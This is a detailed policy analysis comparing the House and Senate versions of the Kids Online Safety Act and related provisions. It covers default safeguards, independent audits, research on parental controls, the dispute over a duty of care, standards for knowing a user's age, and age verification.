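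A platform may not facilitate advertising of narcotic drugs, cannabis, tobacco, gambling or alcohol to a user it knows to be a minor. It must also label posts in which other users endorse products for payment, so that minors can recognize them as advertising. The broader ban on targeted advertising to minors is in COPPA 2.0.

Each platform would have to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor any relevant information and access to its systems. The auditor must consult parents, health organizations and experts in freedom of expression. The audit then has to report:

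- how many users in the United States the platform knows to be minors, and the median and mean time they spend on it;
- how many times anyone used the safeguards, the parental tools and the teen messaging controls that year;
- how many reports of harm the platform received, by type of harm, and how promptly and substantively it responded;
- its policies on the four harms, the personal data it collects from minors and why, and any process it has for evaluating design features.

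The results go to the FTC within 30 days. Guthrie's office describes the audit as public, but the platform has to publish only the figures in the first two items, within 45 days, and need not publish the number of harm reports. A parent choosing between two apps could therefore compare how long teenagers spend on each, but not how often users had reported sexual exploitation, unless the companies chose to publish that figure.

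### The first day for a 12-year-old and a 15-year-old

Suppose an app admits children of all ages, knows how old these two users are, and offers direct messages, autoplay, a personalized feed and purchases. Their settings on the day they join would look roughly like this.

| Setting | 12-year-old | 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | Probably off; the parent can turn them on | Strictest available limit; the teenager can loosen it, and the parent can see the setting and get alerts about new contacts |
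| Profile suggestions to adults | Off; the parent can change this | Off; the teenager can change this, and the parent can see it |
| Online status | Hidden; the parent can change this | Hidden; the teenager can change this, and the parent can see it |
| Location sharing with outside companies | Strictest available limit; the parent can change this | Strictest available limit; the teenager can change this, and the parent can see it |
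| Autoplay and infinite scroll | Strictest available limit; the parent can change it | Strictest available limit; the teenager can change it, and the parent can see it |
| Personalized feed | Probably off; the parent can turn it on | Probably off; the teenager can turn it on, and the parent can see this |
| Time limit | Probably the strictest parental limit the app offers; the parent can change it | None until the teenager or parent sets one |
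| Purchases | Restricted until the parent allows them | Unrestricted until the parent acts |

The bill gives a 12-year-old the same six safeguards as a 15-year-old and does not specify who prevails if child and parent disagree. Presumably the parent does, because parents of under-13s can "manage, change, and control" the settings. It is also uncertain whether the default rule covers time limits, because it refers to the most protective setting "with respect to privacy and safety," and a company might argue that an hour of watching cartoons affects neither.

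By the evening, the 15-year-old could have turned autoplay and the personalized feed back on and let the app suggest her profile to adults. Her parents could see each change but not reverse it, though they could still limit her time and spending. The same would be true for the 12-year-old's parents once he turned 13, unless the app gave them more control than the bill requires.

### Where the duties are loose

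The House bill requires platforms to let minors "limit" design features that encourage compulsive usage, but it doesn't specify how much. An app could stop autoplay after three videos or after three hours, and either would be a limit. The bill doesn't direct the FTC to write rules setting a number, so the first guidance on how strict a limit must be would probably come from lawsuits.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to more specific rules in a settlement with a large group of states. The settlement would generally limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and block access from midnight to 6 a.m., according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The apps would also pause automatically after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes, Verdict reported. Teenagers could remove the daily limit only with a parent's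 permission, and direct messages would be exempt, according to CyberInsider. The settlement still needed court approval in November, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*.

The comparison is a little unfair to the House. Meta and the states negotiated terms for two apps that both sides knew well, whereas the KIDS Act has to cover everything from TikTok to a model railway forum. A two-hour limit might be sensible on one service and pointless on another. A fixed number would also not cover design features that companies invent later. But Congress could have asked the FTC to set limits by type of service. Without something like that, a company can choose a generous limit and wait to see whether anyone sues.

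The default rule has a related weakness. Defaults must match the most protective option "available on the covered platform," and the platform decides which options to make available. A company that offers only moderate and weak limits on notifications complies by starting minors on moderate. If it adds a strict option for worried families, it must make that option the default for every user it knows to be under 17. A company that earns money from teenagers' time would therefore have a reason never to build the strict option. The FTC could argue that a token limit isn't a safeguard at all, and it might win in an extreme case.

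The House bill requires the auditor to consider best practices and describe what the platform does, but not to determine whether the safeguards work or whether the platform complies with the law. Under the Meta settlement, by contrast, an independent auditor would assess how effective the safety features are, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, and the public would get summaries of the findings. Most of the settlement's obligations would last 10 years, while the House audits would have the advantage of continuing indefinitely and covering every platform. The FTC could also open an investigation based on an unfavorable description in a House audit.

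Even the figures that platforms must publish would be hard to interpret. The audit counts how many times anyone has "exercised" a safeguard, but the bill leaves unclear whether that includes leaving a default setting on or turning it off. The second case matters a great deal, because a default that most teenagers switch off in the first week protects few of them. If turning a setting off counts, a company could report a large number that consisted mainly of teenagers disabling their protections.

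### Whether defaults and parental controls work

Several large platforms already have settings like the ones House KOSA would require. According to the Congressional Research Service, Instagram makes accounts private by default for users under 18 and lets parents set daily time limits, and TikTok and Snapchat have their own safeguards. No federal law requires these settings, so the companies could withdraw them at any time. Researchers have been able to test how well these voluntary versions work.

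Arturo Béjar, a Meta whistleblower, assessed Instagram's safety tools in March 2025 using teen test accounts. That June and July, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University worked with him to verify the results independently, according to Fairplay, which published them in *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). The BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims* reported that they rated 30 of 47 tools as "substantially ineffective or no longer exist." Only 17% worked as Meta had described, according to Fairplay. Meta disputed the findings. Fairplay used the results to campaign for KOSA, so they warrant some caution, though the university researchers' check makes them harder to dismiss.

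Researchers at the same two universities then ran a larger test of child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube from December 2025 to June 2026, with support from the nonprofit Heat Initiative, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online*. They described it in the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* as the first independent audit of the child safety tools that the four platforms advertise. They used fake teen and adult accounts to check whether each feature did what the company claimed and whether a child would ever come across it.

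Northeastern Global News reported in *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* that 35 of 86 features passed and 51 failed. Nine of the failed features were classed as missing because the researchers could not trigger them even by following the company's instructions. Another 34 were broken or easy to get around, sometimes by misspelling a blocked word, and eight worked but were buried so deep in the settings that a child was unlikely to find them. Only one in three tools against compulsive use, such as screen time limits and break reminders, passed. TikTok replied that its internal review showed its features working as intended. YouTube cited its own figure that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that the tools gave them confidence.

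YouTube's figure measures parents' confidence, while the researchers measured whether the tools worked, so both could be right. The tests used a handful of fake accounts, so a feature that failed might work more often for real users. The tests also can't show whether a feature that works as advertised improves a teenager's health.

Laura Edelson, who led the research, concluded that making the safest experience the default "works very well." Her examples include Instagram's private teen accounts and TikTok's version for under-13s, who can watch videos but can't comment or send messages. This supports the House's requirement that platforms start minors on protective settings. The failures point to a weakness in the House version's audit, because an auditor could describe a platform's break reminders without checking whether they appear. If they never appear, the platform has arguably failed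 to provide a safeguard, and the FTC could act on that.

The evidence for parental controls is much weaker, and few families use the ones that platforms offer. On Discord and Snapchat, fewer than 1% of minors had a parent using the monitoring tools, according to company figures collected by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. On Instagram, fewer than 10% of teenagers' accounts had supervision turned on at the end of 2022. More parents use the controls built into devices. In a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, 47% of parents said they used screen time controls on smartphones and 35% said they used controls on game consoles.

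Instagram's number has probably risen since. Meta announced in *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) that enrollment among US teenagers had more than doubled in a year. It gave no starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 4% to 9% or from 20% to 45%. The House audit wouldn't necessarily clear this up, because it counts uses of the parental tools, not the families using them. One parent who adjusted a time limit every week could account for 52 uses a year.

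Part of the trouble is that teenagers use about 40 apps on average, according to research by the University of Michigan and Common Sense Media that the California committee cited, and most platforms have separate controls. Guthrie's fact sheet says parents will get a "centralized interface" for managing tools and permissions, but House KOSA only requires each platform to provide tools of its own. Meta has combined its controls for Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its virtual reality service in one place, but a parent whose child also uses TikTok and Snapchat still has to manage those apps separately.

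Companies have nevertheless been moving toward parental controls. Researchers at the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group, examined 108 safety and privacy changes that 70 platforms made between 2024 and 2026, mostly under pressure from British and European rules. At Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat, protective defaults were the largest category of change before 2024, but tools such as parental controls have since overtaken them, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). The researchers found little independently audited evidence that many of these tools work or that families use them.

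Earlier studies also do not show that the tools protect children whose parents use them. Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone reviewed the research in 2023 and found only one study that compared children's online experiences before and after their parents adopted controls, and it found no effect. Most of the other studies measured parents' satisfaction, and even those had mixed results. The California committee cites a 2024 report by the British regulator Ofcom, in which 40% of teenagers had taken steps to evade their parents' supervision and 68% knew ways to do so.

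## The missing duty of care

House KOSA protects teenagers mainly through settings and parental tools. Senate KOSA has similar settings, but it also holds companies responsible for how they design their products. The Senate bill's sponsors reject the House bill because it leaves out that responsibility.

On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee replaced the text of S. 1748 with a substitute by Blackburn and approved it by voice vote, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Later that month, the Congressional Research Service compared the amended bill with the House version. The substitute matches the bill Blackburn introduced in May 2025 on every point in that comparison, including the duty of care's central sentence, the mental health harms and the types of service covered. The comparison doesn't cover the tests for foreseeability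 and causation or who may sue, so the substitute may have changed those.

### The two sentences

The dispute is about one sentence in each bill:

- Senate KOSA would require a platform to "exercise reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature" in order to "prevent and mitigate" listed harms to minors.
- House KOSA would require a platform to "establish, implement, maintain, and enforce reasonable policies, practices, and procedures that address" a shorter list of harms.

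Both sentences use the word "reasonable," but the Senate applies it to the product, while the House applies it to the company's policies and how it carries them out. Under the Senate sentence, a company would have to take reasonable care when it designs a feature such as autoplay or a recommendation system, and again when it puts the feature into use. Under the House sentence, a company has to enforce its policies, so an app with a good policy against drug sales and nobody to apply it would break the law. But a company can "address" a harm, as the House sentence requires, without reducing it much.

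The House bill also provides that nothing in this requirement may be read to "impose a duty of care." That line makes it much harder for the FTC to argue that a duty to have reasonable policies is, at least for the four harms on the House list, a duty to act reasonably.

The House sentence is broader in one respect, because it isn't tied to design features. Suppose a dealer spots a 15-year-old in a public comment thread and sells him fentanyl pills. House KOSA would require the platform to have a policy that addresses such sales however they happen. Under Senate KOSA, the FTC would have to identify a design feature that contributed to the sale, and a plain comment box may not qualify.

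Neither sentence depends on whether the company knew a particular user's age, although most of the rules on settings do.

### The harms in each bill

The table compares the harms listed in the U.S. Senate text as introduced with those in section 213 of the House bill, as printed in the Congressional Record.

| Harm | Senate KOSA | House KOSA |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | Yes | No |
| Suicidal behaviors | Yes | No |
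| Substance use disorders | Yes | No, though the list includes the use of narcotic drugs, tobacco, cannabis and alcohol |
| Depressive and anxiety disorders | Only with objectively verifiable, clinically diagnosable symptoms, and only if related to compulsive usage | No |
| Patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage | Yes | No, though minors get a control to limit features that encourage it |
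| Physical violence | If severe, pervasive or objectively offensive enough to affect a major life activity | Threats only, with the same threshold |
| Online harassment | Same threshold as for violence | No |
| Sexual exploitation and abuse | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution, sale or use of narcotic drugs, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol | Yes | Yes |
| Financial harm | From unfair or deceptive practices | From deceptive practices only |

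Only the Senate column includes mental health harms. Even there, depression counts only when it is related to compulsive usage. That item would not cover a boy who becomes depressed after looking at other people's bodies for 20 minutes a day, because he doesn't use the app compulsively. Self-harm isn't on either list by name. "Suicidal behaviors" clearly includes a suicide attempt, but it may not include cutting by a girl who has no wish to die.

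Some House members made their bill sound broader than it is. Bilirakis mentioned eating disorders and self-harm content in the June 29 debate, and Schrier told the House that KOSA would hold companies accountable for harms "from sleeplessness, to eating disorders, to self-harm." Section 213 names none of those. The settings might help with some of them, since a teenager whose app limits autoplay at night may sleep more, but nothing in House KOSA requires a company to have a policy on eating disorders. Schrier probably knew this, because later in the same speech she asked for a duty of care that would cover them.

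The dispute is over both whether companies should have a duty of care and which harms the bill should cover, though The Next Web (2026) described it as a fight "over a single phrase." Congress could settle the two questions separately. If the House added a duty of care but kept its four harms, companies would still owe nothing specific to a teenager with anorexia. If it instead kept its "policies, practices, and procedures" wording and added eating disorders to the list, companies would at least need a policy on them.

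### How the Senate's duty would work

In an ordinary negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that someone owed them a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that the failure caused the injury. Senate KOSA borrows these ideas, but it creates the duty by statute, limits it to listed harms and has a regulator enforce it.

As introduced, the bill applies the duty only where "a reasonable and prudent person" would agree that the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A company whose own researchers found that a beauty filter made many girls feel worse about their bodies would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an eating disorder. This might tempt companies to stop doing such research. But stopping would give them little protection once university researchers had published the same finding, because the test depends on what a reasonable outsider would agree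 was foreseeable.

The reasonable person would also have to agree that the design feature was "a contributing factor." This is a fairly loose test of causation, since a contributing factor need not be the main cause. A strict test would defeat nearly every case about eating disorders, which usually have several causes. But the loose test also gives companies reason to worry, because almost any popular feature contributes a little to some harm.

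If a harm passes both tests, the remaining issue is whether the company took reasonable care. A company that tested a feature, found a risk and took sensible steps to reduce it could comply even if some users later became ill. The bill doesn't define "reasonable care", so companies would learn its meaning largely from FTC cases and court rulings. The FTC would publish guidance on matters such as identifying features that prolong use and evaluating safeguards, but the guidance would not bind the agency or the courts. A company that followed it closely would have good evidence of care but could still lose a case.

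Under the Senate bill, only the FTC could sue over a breach of the duty of care. State attorneys general could enforce the bill's rules on safeguards, disclosure and transparency, but they could not enforce the duty of care or use a breach of it as the basis for liability under state law. The enforcement section gives parents no right to sue either. A mother whose daughter was hospitalized with an eating disorder would have to rely on other laws or on the FTC to act.

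These limits were partly a concession to critics. An earlier revision restricted enforcement by state attorneys general to address concerns about speech and privacy, according to the American Action Forum's *KOSA Updates Seek To Address Critics’ Concerns*. The result is a little odd because the Senate's stronger duty has a single enforcer, while the FTC and every state attorney general could enforce the House's weaker requirement.

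### A feed full of dieting videos

Suppose a 14-year-old watches a few workout videos on a video-sharing app that knows her age. The app's recommendation system shows her more of them, then videos about fasting for days at a time. After a month, extreme dieting makes up a third of her feed, although she has never searched for it. She stops eating lunch, and a doctor diagnoses anorexia.

Under Senate KOSA, the FTC could investigate. The bill counts personalized recommendation systems as design features and includes eating disorders in its list of harms. Foreseeability would probably be the easiest element to prove, because Instagram's effects on teenage girls have received so much public attention since the Haugen leak.

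The company would contest causation more strongly. Its records would show how often the system had picked dieting videos, but the girl might have started dieting first, and her interest in the videos might have been a symptom of the illness. The FTC could answer that the bill requires only a contributing factor and that a feed can worsen an illness it didn't start. It might also rely on evidence about teenagers in general, since an agency suing over a design doesn't necessarily have to prove how one girl became ill.

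Then the FTC would have to show that the company had not taken reasonable care. The company would have a good defense if it had capped how often its feed could repeat dieting videos to minors, but the cap had missed a new slang term for fasting. The FTC would have a strong case if engineers had proposed a cap and managers had rejected it because it reduced viewing time.

Under House KOSA, by contrast, Section 213 wouldn't apply to the videos unless another harm was involved, such as an account using them to sell her a fake diet supplement. That could count as financial harm from a deceptive practice.

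The House settings would matter more. Her personalized feed would probably have been off by default, but once she turned it on, her parents couldn't overrule her. She could limit certain types of recommendation, but the bill doesn't say which types a company must offer, so she might not be able to limit "dieting". As long as these controls worked, the company would comply with House KOSA even if its staff knew what the feed was showing her. Her family might still have a claim under state law.

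The default could prevent the whole episode, and checking a default is much simpler than proving what caused an eating disorder. The Senate bill shares this advantage of rules about settings, because it has nearly the same default rule alongside the duty.

Default safeguards also leave a gap that the duty of care could fill. Under both bills, a feed doesn't count as personalized if it ranks videos only by the user's age, language or town. If fasting videos became popular with 14-year-olds, such a feed could show them to a 14-year-old even with every safeguard on. Under the Senate text, the company could still have to take care with that feed, because the definition of a design feature includes anything that will encourage or increase minors' use of the platform.

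### Other differences in the Senate text

The senators also object that the House bill leaves out too many services. *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act* (Casper, 2026) reported that Blumenthal and Cantwell raised this on a press call three days before the House vote. Senate KOSA covers online platforms, video games, messaging apps and streaming services that minors use or are reasonably likely to use. Its many exceptions include nonprofits, schools, libraries, email services and news sites that aren't also forums.

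Some smaller differences in the introduced text also make the Senate bill stricter. It counts use as compulsive if it "significantly impacts" a major life activity, while the House bill requires that it "substantially limits" one. A teenager whose grades slip because of late-night scrolling might meet only the first test. The Senate bill also requires platforms to keep a chronological feed available to minors who opt out of a personalized one. Its ban on interfaces that obstruct the safeguards applies whether or not the company acted knowingly, so an enforcer would have less to prove.

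The House bill differs from the Senate bill in more than the missing duty of care. It would take effect after 12 months instead of 18, and its rules on direct messages are more detailed.

### Compliance on paper

Blackburn told the August committee session that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version and called it "toothless," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026) reported that the sponsors had already declared it "dead" in the Senate. They mainly argue that companies will do only what a list of rules requires. A company could install every control in the House bill, write four policies, pay for an audit and still run a feed it knows is harmful.

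The dieting example shows that this could happen, but Blackburn's own main example helps her case less. In her June 17 floor speech, printed in the Congressional Record, she described a test of Kik, a messaging app popular with teenagers. A researcher at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group, opened an account posing as a 12-year-old girl. Strangers sent sexual messages and nude photos within seconds, even though the app's filter for sexual content was on.

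If those facts are right, Kik's safeguards did little in practice. But the House list also includes sexual exploitation, and House KOSA would require a platform to enforce its policies against such exploitation. A filter that fails within a minute is probably not reasonable enforcement. Some of the messages might fall outside the House bill's definition of exploitation, which follows existing federal crimes, but the Senate bill's definition relies on much the same crimes.

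Kik might escape the House bill because the bill's definition of a covered platform fits messaging apps badly. The Senate bill lists messaging applications but excludes some "wireless messaging" services whose main function is sending messages directly between people. Kik's lawyers could argue that this exception applies. The Kik example is therefore a better argument for covering more services than for a duty of care.

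The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns for online safety laws, supports the duty for a broader reason. It wrote in *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* that its research shows technology companies rarely take reasonable steps to prevent harm unless the law makes them. The many failed safety features that researchers found on large platforms are consistent with that, but the companies had offered those features voluntarily. Their failure is a reason to regulate them, as the House bill would, but it doesn't show that companies would neglect features that the FTC could sue them over.

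Even under a duty of care, companies could still comply only on paper. A company would commission risk assessments, keep minutes of safety meetings, and save these records in case the FTC investigated. Some of that work would lead to product changes, but some would only help the company defend itself. The duty would, however, let the FTC argue that the paperwork was not enough.

Bereaved parents have made this argument for years. Before the June deal, CT Mirror reported that ParentsSOS, a group of families who attribute their children's deaths to content the children saw online, objected to both the loss of the duty of care and the House bill's effect on state laws. Guthrie and Pallone's agreement largely met the objection about state laws by letting states go further, but it did not resolve the objection about the duty.

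### The risk in court

House leaders worry instead that a court would block the duty of care before it protected anyone, an argument that Bilirakis and Trahan both made. Zweifel-Keegan reports that House negotiators replaced the general duty with specific rules on design and operation in response to concerns that the duty would lead platforms to censor constitutionally protected speech.

The risk is real, since courts have already blocked some state laws on children's use of the internet, but it doesn't require Congress to leave the duty out. Both bills have a severability clause, which normally keeps the rest of a law in force when a court strikes down one part. If Congress passed House KOSA with a duty of care and a court then struck down the duty, teenagers would have roughly the same protections as under the current bill.

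Enacting a duty of care that courts then struck down could do some harm. Companies and the FTC might spend years in litigation, and a defeat could set a precedent that weakened other child safety laws. A judge could also decide that the duty was too closely connected to other provisions to be removed alone. These are reasons for caution, but they are a weaker argument against the duty than the claim that it would bring down the whole bill.

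The House version could still face First Amendment challenges. The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators expect challenges to the definition of a covered platform in both bills. If a court struck down that definition, all of KOSA's requirements would become invalid too.

House Democrats' second reply is Pallone's point that states can add their own duties of care. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about the courts, because the First Amendment limits states as well as Congress. The freedom to pass a state duty of care is of little use if courts would strike it down, and if they would uphold it, the legal case for leaving one out of the federal bill is weak.

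The two replies can be partly reconciled. States might try different wordings, and a loss for one state would do less damage than a loss for a federal statute. Congress could then copy whatever survived. This is a sensible but slow way to develop a law, and Blackburn and Blumenthal want a strong federal standard instead.

### Lawful speech

Civil liberties groups object that companies would stop recommending helpful posts along with harmful ones to avoid being sued. Suppose a 19-year-old posts a video about recovering from anorexia. It mentions calories and shows old photographs, but it might help a girl who is ill. Software can't reliably distinguish it from a video that encourages starvation, and paying people to check each video is expensive. A company could show reasonable care more cheaply by no longer recommending anything about eating disorders to anyone who might be under 17.

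Senate KOSA has a clause meant to prevent this. Under it, the duty doesn't require a platform to keep minors from information about preventing or mitigating the listed harms, or from content they deliberately search for. The clause restrains an overzealous regulator, but it doesn't stop companies from being overcautious, which is the groups' main fear. A company may still choose to block the recovery video, and the clause gives the 19-year-old no remedy if it does. Another provision expressly leaves platforms free to take reasonable measures against "other harmful material."

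Blumenthal answers that the bill is about design. CT Mirror quoted him as saying that "there's nothing in our bill that restricts First Amendment free expression." Blackburn made the same point by comparing the bill to a car safety standard, which ensures that a car is safe to drive without dictating its paint color. JD Supra's *Comprehensive Online Safety Legislation Comes to the US* noted that S. 1748 focuses on platform design, whereas British and European laws regulate harmful content more directly.

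How well this answer works depends on the harm. Infinite scroll can keep a boy awake until 3 a.m. whatever he is watching, so a rule against designs that cause compulsive usage doesn't have to involve judging the videos. With eating disorders, the problem is what the videos show. Nobody would expect the 14-year-old's feed to make her anorexic if it had repeated woodworking videos just as persistently. A duty to prevent eating disorders therefore leads a company to judge content, even if the statute refers only to features. Blackburn's car analogy is convincing for compulsive usage but much less so for the harms that she and the parents talk about most.

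The other fear is about who enforces the law. In *Floor Speech*, Senator Rand Paul (2024) argued that a duty of care for mental health would inevitably stifle protected speech. Mike Lee, who also voted no in 2024, wrote that the FTC would be able to censor whatever it considered a cause of "anxiety" or "depression," according to NewsNation's *These 3 senators voted against children online safety bills*. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has the opposite political worry. After the August vote, he said he feared that officials could turn the bill against LGBTQ+ young people, and that the Trump administration's FTC was already targeting transgender children (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026).

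The introduced text offers some protection against both scenarios. It bars the FTC from enforcing the duty on the basis of users' viewpoints. To sue over anxiety attributed to an online support group for transgender teenagers, the agency would also have to show clinically diagnosable symptoms, a link to compulsive usage and a design feature that contributed. That would be difficult, but an investigation is much easier to start, and a company might stop recommending the group to end the inquiry. The House list gives a hostile agency less opportunity to apply this kind of pressure, since few people dispute that child sexual abuse and fentanyl sales are harmful.

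Technology companies also have objections. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, wrote to the committee before the August vote that the standards were vague and that parents should remain their children's main guides online. The complaint about vagueness has some force, because the bill doesn't define reasonable care. The argument about parents is weaker, because few of them use the controls on these companies' apps.

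### Voting for the bill and asking for the duty

Schrier accepted most of the senators' criticism but still voted for the House bill. She wanted companies to answer for harms including anxiety, depression, addiction, eating disorders and suicidality, which are much the same as those the House left out of the Senate's list. She hoped that talks with the Senate would add them. Castor, who had worked on KOSA with Bilirakis, likewise said she hoped the Senate would adopt "a very strong bill."

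This was a reasonable bet. If the House had passed nothing, there would have been no House text to negotiate over, and the Senate's 91 votes in 2024 had not been enough to get one. But House leaders might treat their bill as the final offer, because they had already shown they could pass it without a duty of care. Blackburn and Blumenthal evidently saw that danger and rejected the bill within hours of the vote.

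A compromise between the two texts is possible. The House committee's 2024 draft had a narrower duty of care that applied only to the largest companies, and Congress could also limit a duty to compulsive usage and the four harms that both chambers already list. Such a duty would be easier to defend against the free speech objection, because it would seldom require a company to decide which lawful videos are bad for teenagers. But it would do little for the girl with the dieting videos unless her use of the app had become compulsive.

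## How a platform is taken to know a user's age, and the free speech objections

Most of the House bill's protections for teenagers apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. A 14-year-old who signs up with a false birth year gets adult settings unless the law treats the company as knowing they are a minor. Current law seldom does, because COPPA requires actual knowledge, which rewards companies for not checking users' ages. The main privacy objection to both versions of KOSA is that a stricter rule would give companies a reason to check everyone's age.

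### Three ways of knowing

The Congressional Research Service expects courts to read the House's main standard, "should have known," as treating a company as if it knew whatever a reasonably diligent person would have learned. The standard for market research and data brokers is "willful disregard," which carelessness alone wouldn't meet.

Senate KOSA covers actual knowledge and knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances," which depends on the facts rather than on what the company believed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Online Safety Legislation Hits Congress* (2026) quotes a related children's bill under which enforcers would weigh the "totality of the circumstances," including whether "a reasonable and prudent person" would have known. If courts read Senate KOSA the same way, its standard would probably be close to the House's, as Bernard suggests.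 The two could still differ, because "should have known" suggests that a company must make reasonable inquiries, while "fairly implied" may cover only what follows from facts it already has.

Suppose a 14-year-old girl joins a video-sharing app and enters a birth date that makes her 21. She posts about her ninth-grade algebra class, most of her friends are 14 or 15, and a dozen of them wish her a happy 14th birthday. Whether the company "knows" she is a minor would depend on what it has done with this information.

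| What the company has | House KOSA, games, chatbots and COPPA 2.0 | Market research and data brokers | Senate KOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the birth date she typed in | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Her posts, which no employee or software has checked for signs of age | Arguable | Doesn't know | Arguable |
| An advertising system that places her among users aged 13 to 16 | Probably knows | Probably doesn't know, unless the company deliberately avoided confirming it | Probably knows |
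| A moderator's note that she looks about 14, and a manager's order not to look further | Knows | Probably knows | Knows |
| A message from her mother giving her real age | Knows | Knows | Knows |

Oddly, the company in the advertising example would have to give the girl protective settings but could probably still run market research on her.

Posts that a platform has not checked are the hardest case. Searching them for birthday greetings takes little effort, and if most large platforms did it, a court would probably expect a diligent company to do it too. The House standard could therefore become stricter over time without any change to the law. A court would presumably be more willing to excuse a forum run by two volunteers than TikTok for not searching.

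The American trial lawyers' association (AAJ, 2026) had objected that companies could avoid responsibility under the March bill's willful disregard standard, whereas state laws hold them responsible if they reasonably should have known a child was on their platform. In the advertising example, whether the girl gets any safeguards probably depends on the June change.

The House bill would give companies little official help with the new standard. Unlike the Senate bill, it would not have the FTC publish guidance, with best practices and examples, on when a platform is taken to know a user's age. It would create a partnership under the Commerce Department to publish a playbook covering age verification and estimation, but the partnership could take until three years after enactment to publish it, two years after most of the duties begin.

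### Whether companies would check everyone's age

House KOSA provides that nothing in it requires an age gate or age verification, and COPPA 2.0 has a matching clause. A third clause, covering the whole act, provides that companies don't have to collect age information they don't already collect in the normal course of business. The parts on video games and chatbots have no age verification clause of their own, so game and chatbot providers would have to rely on the general one.

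Under these clauses, if the FTC sued over the 14-year-old, it couldn't argue that the company broke the law merely by failing to ask for her identification. It would have to rely on information the company already had, such as the advertising category. But the clauses don't stop a company from checking ages anyway.

Critics expect the bill to lead many companies to check users' ages. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it "will incentivize age verification" and put the privacy of adults and children at risk, according to Biometric Update's *House child safety deal reignites debate over age verification*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed to the number of different age rules in the package and argued in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* (2026) that many companies would decide it was safest to check ages across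 their entire platforms. Supporters reply that the bill avoids a platform-wide mandate, according to Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules*.

The supporters are right about the text, and EFF's title overstates it. But EFF is mainly predicting how companies will behave, and the supporters' reply doesn't address that. The prediction is plausible because a company might face a lawsuit from the FTC or a state attorney general if it treats a child as an adult, but might get only a complaint if it treats an adult as a child.

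The Congressional Research Service noted that some operators might comply by verifying ages, while others might change their services for all users. The second approach would work fairly well for most of the settings in House KOSA. An app could turn autoplay off and hide online status for everyone by default, without needing to know who was 15, and a 30-year-old who disliked this could change it in a minute.

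COPPA 2.0 would ban targeted advertising to anyone a company knows, or should have known, is under 18. A company that treated every user as a minor would give up its most profitable advertising, so it has a financial reason to separate adults from teenagers. It wouldn't necessarily ask for documents. Age verification usually relies on a document or official record, while age estimation software guesses from a person's face or behavior. A company that already estimates ages to sell advertising could use the same estimates for safety. Users wouldn't have to upload a driver's license, but the company would have a legal reason to keep analyzing everyone's behavior.

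Age estimation would have to be very precise to match the bill's age limits. Parents get the most control over children under 13, the privacy rules change at 14, House KOSA stops applying at 17, and the targeted advertising ban ends at 18. An estimate accurate to within two years could separate a 30-year-old from a 14-year-old, but it couldn't reliably separate a 16-year-old from an 18-year-old.

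Small error rates also produce large numbers of mistakes. Imagine a platform with 100 million adult users and 10 million minors, whose software wrongly labels 5% of the adults as minors and 10% of the minors as adults. The software would miss 1 million minors and flag 14 million people as minors, of whom 5 million, or more than a third, would be adults. These rates are invented, but even a 1% error rate would mislabel a million adults on a platform that size.

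If the platform asked those adults for proof of age, some couldn't provide it. Jenna Leventoff and Christopher Anders of the ACLU argued that people may lack identification or digital skills, and that others may avoid lawful material because they fear a data breach, Common Dreams reported. The House bill limits what pornography sites can do with data from age checks, but House KOSA has no such limits for platforms that check ages voluntarily. COPPA 2.0 protects only minors' data, so an adult who uploaded a passport to a video app would have to rely on other laws to protect it.

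The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Congress doesn't need to abandon the "actual knowledge" standard* argued for keeping the present rule and warned that changing it would reduce privacy for users of all ages. Keeping the rule would greatly reduce the pressure to check ages, but the 14-year-old with the false birth date would get no protection until someone told the company her age.

EFF made a similar argument against the Senate bill in August, saying that the duty of care only works if services know which users are minors, which would push more of them toward age checks. This overstates what the bill requires, because the duty doesn't depend on knowing a particular user's age and a company could make a feature safer for everyone. The prediction that more services would check ages is more convincing, because changing a profitable feature only for teenagers would usually cost less than changing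 it for everyone.

### Age checks on pornography sites

Only one part of the KIDS Act, the Shielding Children's Retinas from Egregious Exposure on the Net (SCREEN) Act, requires age checks. It applies to public websites where more than one-third of the material is sexual material harmful to minors (people under 18). The definition of such material covers only images and video, so a site devoted to written erotica would not have to check ages.

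The bill doesn't specify how to measure one-third. A site could count files, pages or minutes of video, and might get a different answer with each method. The threshold can also exempt sites with very large collections. A general video service with 10 million pornographic clips would not have to check ages under the SCREEN Act if those clips made up only a quarter of its library.

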